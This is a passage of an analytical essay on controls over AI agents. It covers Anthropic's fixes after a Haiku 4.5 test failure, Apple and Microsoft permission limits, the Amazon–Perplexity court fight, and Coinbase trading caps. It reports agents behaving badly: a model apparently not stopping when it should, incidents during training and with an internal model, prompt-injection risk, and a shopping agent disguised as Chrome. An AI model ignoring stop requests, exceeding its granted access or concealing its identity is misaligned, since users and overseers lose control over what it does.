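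Anthropic said the newly reported cases had minimal real-world impact. It built tools to detect and block such behavior, which stopped all the reported cases in testing, and it is extending alignment training to web search and computer use. Those changes could help customers too, but the limit on live internet access covers Anthropic's internal evaluations, not customers' use of Haiku 4.5. One failed test isn't enough reason to withdraw a product, particularly without knowing how often the model makes the same mistake, but it does give customers reason to want the scaffold to enforce a confirmation step, so that stopping doesn't depend on the model's obedience.

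### Apple's and Microsoft's controls

Apple and Microsoft make the operating systems that many agents run on, so they can restrict an agent without its developer's agreement. On a Mac, many agents ask for Full Disk Access, which lets software view, change or delete files across the system. In November 2026 Apple warned developers that granting this access puts all the data on a Mac at risk, according to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*.

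The previous version of macOS had a single setting that let an app read and send email, record the screen and control other apps, among other things. macOS 27.3, which Apple was expected to release to the public in December, splits this setting into one permission for assistive technologies and another for software that automates tasks. A user can let an agent work with Mail but not Messages, and can require an app to ask every time it needs access. An indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another.

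Choosing which apps an agent can access may protect people more than the repeated permission requests will. Claude Code users approved nearly all of their permission prompts, and Mac users may also start approving requests without reading them. A user who blocks an agent from Messages only has to decide once, and the block stays in place when they aren't paying attention. But Apple isn't removing Full Disk Access, and apps that already have it will keep it, so someone who gave an agent access to the whole disk last year gets no extra protection unless they change their settings.

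Apple has commercial reasons for the new rules. It advertises its devices as private, and its assistant Siri competes with ChatGPT and Claude for some of the same work. The rules apply to any app that asks for these permissions, but they will help Siri against its rivals if it can do similar jobs without showing users such stark warnings. They may also help the rivals, since a user who would never give an agent access to the whole disk might give it access to one folder.

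In a security post on October 19, Microsoft described a system for employers that would narrow an agent's access during a task. For example, an agent that came across untrusted material could lose permission to change company data but still be able to read it, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026). The system could also require a person to approve a consequential action, or isolate or stop the agent at the highest levels of risk. An agent could never have more authority than the employee who sponsors it.

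This reduces the damage a successful prompt injection can do. If the broker's agent opened a suspicious supplier's page, it could keep comparing tariffs but couldn't sign anything. But the system would have to detect the risk before the agent acted, and it might miss an attack subtle enough to fool the agent.

Microsoft sells both workplace agents and security software, so it profits if companies use more agents and manage them through Microsoft. Its software can detect dozens of types of agent on employees' computers, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A company afraid to allow such agents may be more willing once it can see and restrict them. Microsoft's controls, like Apple's, could therefore lead to wider use of agents that each have less access.

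### Amazon against Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out altogether. The agent, part of Perplexity's Comet browser, can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of accessing accounts covertly, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon also says that Perplexity agreed to an earlier pause on such shopping, then turned the feature back on and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

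In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent in Perplexity's Comet from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban on August 4, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon had relied on a federal anti-hacking law that prohibits people from accessing computers without authorization. Because the agent needs a user's direction to use Amazon, the court decided that it was the user who "accessed" the site, and that Amazon would probably lose this claim. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

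The appeals court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity can therefore shop on Amazon for its users while the lawsuit continues in the trial court, where Amazon could still win.

Rijo (2026) concludes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. That goes further than the ruling, which concerned a temporary order under federal and Californian computer-access laws. Amazon can presumably also try to detect and block agents by technical means.

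Security may not be Amazon's only concern. Perplexity said Amazon wants to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site. Perplexity has an obvious interest in saying so, but shops that sell advertising do lose viewers when software does the browsing. Amazon can have that motive and still be right that an agent with access to customer accounts is a security risk.

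The ruling may also affect who is responsible when an agent does harm. If courts treat the user as the person who acts, outsiders will find it harder to sue the company that sold the agent. A seller safe from such lawsuits would have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect outsiders, just as the broker in the earlier example kept its human check only if it bore more than half the cost of its mistakes. But the court decided only who accessed a website under anti-hacking laws, and didn't decide who pays when an agent signs the wrong contract.

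The court's reasoning depended on a user directing Comet to Amazon, so an agent that decided by itself to visit a shop might not get the same treatment. This could encourage cautious sellers of agents to have the user start each purchase, though that alone wouldn't require the user to approve the final order.

New federal restrictions seem unlikely soon. After President Trump discussed AI dangers with China's president in September, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported.

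### What customers will hand over

Customers can refuse to use an agent even if no court restricts it. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports a survey by PYMNTS Intelligence and the payments company Thredd in which 63% of consumers would let an agent compare credit offers, but only 49% would let it fill out and submit an application. If everyone who would allow the application would also allow the comparison, about 22% of those who would allow the comparison would refuse the application.

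This supports Drexler's expectation that people will want to keep consequential choices for themselves. But nearly half of consumers say they would let software apply for credit for them, which is a large market. Survey answers are also an uncertain guide to what people will do. Most early users of ChatGPT agent soon stopped using it, while many Claude Code users gave their agent more freedom than its default settings allowed.

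Sellers can try to win over hesitant customers by letting them set limits on an agent instead of asking them to approve its actions. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a service for trading agents in June 2026 and added new controls in November. Customers can limit the size of each trade and the total amount traded in 24 hours. They can also set a percentage loss at which the agent stops. With a $5,000 portfolio and a 10% threshold, the agent would stop placing trades once the portfolio fell below $4,500, and the customer would have to turn trading back on. The remaining investments could still lose value after that.

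Under this arrangement, a customer can let the agent trade all night without approving anything and still limit how much it trades. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, expects billions of agents to make transactions, and the company wants to provide their accounts. Its controls limit what a bad agent can do, which also makes it easier for nervous customers to try using an agent.

### Why research stopped and products didn't

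OpenAI and Anthropic made real sacrifices to restrain models in research, but they kept selling agents that use the same kinds of tools. The simplest explanation is that they stopped work where the accidents happened. The Hugging Face breach involved an internal model with reduced safeguards, and the September incident happened during training, so shutting down a customer's shopping agent would not have fixed either problem.

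Commercial pressure probably also played a part, since some customers could switch to a rival the same day if they lost a tool they pay for. These explanations are hard to separate, because the safest place to make an exception was also the most profitable.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that safety can outweigh sales, at least before a release. The company also took ChatGPT's browser away from subscribers for 12 weeks in 2023, though that was over publishers' paywalls. A harder test would come if a popular agent caused serious, public harm in ordinary use. If the company then removed the tool that caused the harm until it had a fix, even as rivals kept selling theirs, that would be good evidence against Branwen's and Hendrycks's view that competition overrides restraint. A pause of 11 days is too short to test that view, since few customers would have time to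 leave.
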